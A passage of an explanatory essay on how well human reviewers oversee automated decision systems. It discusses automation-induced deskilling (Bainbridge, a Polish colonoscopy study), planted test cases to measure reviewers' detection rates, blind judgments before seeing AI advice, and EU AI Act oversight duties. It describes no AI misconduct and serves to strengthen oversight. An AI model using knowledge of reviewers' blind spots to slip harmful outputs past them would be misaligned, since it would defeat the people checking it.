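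The results also affect audits, because an exception system would probably not escalate code that passes its checks, and an organisation would rely on its audit sample to find these defects. Auditors only have to recognise a fault, and participants recognised 32 of the 71, or 45%. At that rate, the first section's audit of 30,000 clean items would need about 67,000 to support the same claim.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

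The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories and aircraft, that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who watches the machine and takes over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work did, but operators lose skill without practice, and the machine now does most of the work that gave them practice. The operator also has to work out what is going on before she can act, because she hasn't been controlling the process. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators step in so seldom.

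An exception system selects cases in the same way. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges 98% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, and nine out of ten cases are easy. Her overall error rate is 3.8%. If software takes over all the easy cases, her error rate rises to 20% even though her skill hasn't changed. A company that plans its system with the old figure will expect only about a fifth of the errors it gets. If she then loses skill because she no longer sees easy cases, the rate will rise further.

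MASAI doesn't test this part of the argument, because its radiologists still read thousands of ordinary images. A study of colonoscopy comes closer to testing it. In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can point these out on the screen. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

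*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but the study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods.

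Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have come to rely on the software's prompts and searched less actively without them. That would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but patients would still be worse off when the software was unavailable. When the software is in use, the gain in detection may well exceed the loss. The loss matters more in exception systems, where people have to judge the cases that software can't handle.

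### Planted test cases

Airport security has long used software to make rare targets more common. The software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners afterwards whether they found them. The results also show which screeners are missing targets.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback. The volunteers then continued to detect targets well when targets became rare again. Most of the other remedies in the paper failed. The effect of visible failures in the coding experiment was short-lived, which suggests that the practice would have to be frequent.

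Planting cases also measures the share of harmful cases a reviewer catches, which ordinary records don't contain. A reviewer who gets four planted cases a day will see 100 in five weeks. If she catches 80, her true detection rate for such cases is probably between 71% and 87%. An organisation would need many months to learn as much from real harmful cases, and it would never find out about the ones that everybody missed.

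Planted cases have to be realistic, because reviewers may learn to recognise them. An organisation can plant only the kinds of harm it has thought of. Reviewers who expect more harmful cases will also stop more harmless ones. The software must block a planted payment or command even if the reviewer approves it.

### Routine work and blind judgments

Rotating reviewers through routine work should preserve some of the practice that Bainbridge worried people would lose, but the colonoscopy study suggests this may not be enough. The Polish doctors still did many examinations without AI after the software arrived, and detection fell in those examinations. Rotation might work better if the routine work included feedback, but none of these studies tested that.

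Another remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the software's verdict. MASAI partly did this. Its radiologists saw the risk score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of the reading. The trial didn't compare this with showing the marks immediately. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested similar designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants who had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who were simply given advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, so an organisation under time pressure would be tempted to drop them.

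In an exception system, the reviewer knows that the software flagged every case in her queue. She can judge cases blind only if the queue also contains routine items. Suppose she checks 48 alerts a day, of which four are harmful. If six random routine items and four planted harmful cases replace ten of those alerts, she can't tell which is which, and about 1 in 7 items is harmful instead of 1 in 12. The routine items keep her in practice and add to the audit sample, and the planted cases measure her detection rate. However, she reviews ten fewer alerts a day, which is about a fifth of her capacity.

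She also needs to see why the software escalated a case, since the participants in the coding experiment mostly failed because they lacked evidence. She could record her own judgment before reading the software's reasons, as in MASAI. Wang and colleagues recommend that a request for review show the proposed effects, the checks already made, the remaining uncertainty and the decision required.

### What European law requires of human overseers

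Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design each high-risk AI system so that its overseers can understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. The overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

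These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would normally cover software that sorts mammograms. Ordinary code review isn't on the Act's list, and the entry on credit scoring expressly exempts fraud detection, so most of the systems in the earlier sections fall outside Article 14.

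The article is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This resembles the double reading that MASAI replaced for most women, and it takes twice the review capacity. The second confirmation adds more if the two people make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both have seen the software's match first.

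Elsewhere, Article 14 focuses on what overseers can know and do, and sets no minimum for how many bad outputs they must catch. Awareness of automation bias seems a weak safeguard, because trained doctors still followed wrong advice and programmers were confident about code they had misjudged. Article 14 would be easier to enforce if regulators asked for results from planted cases. A company could then show that its overseers stop, say, 80% of the harmful outputs they see, rather than only that they have a stop button.
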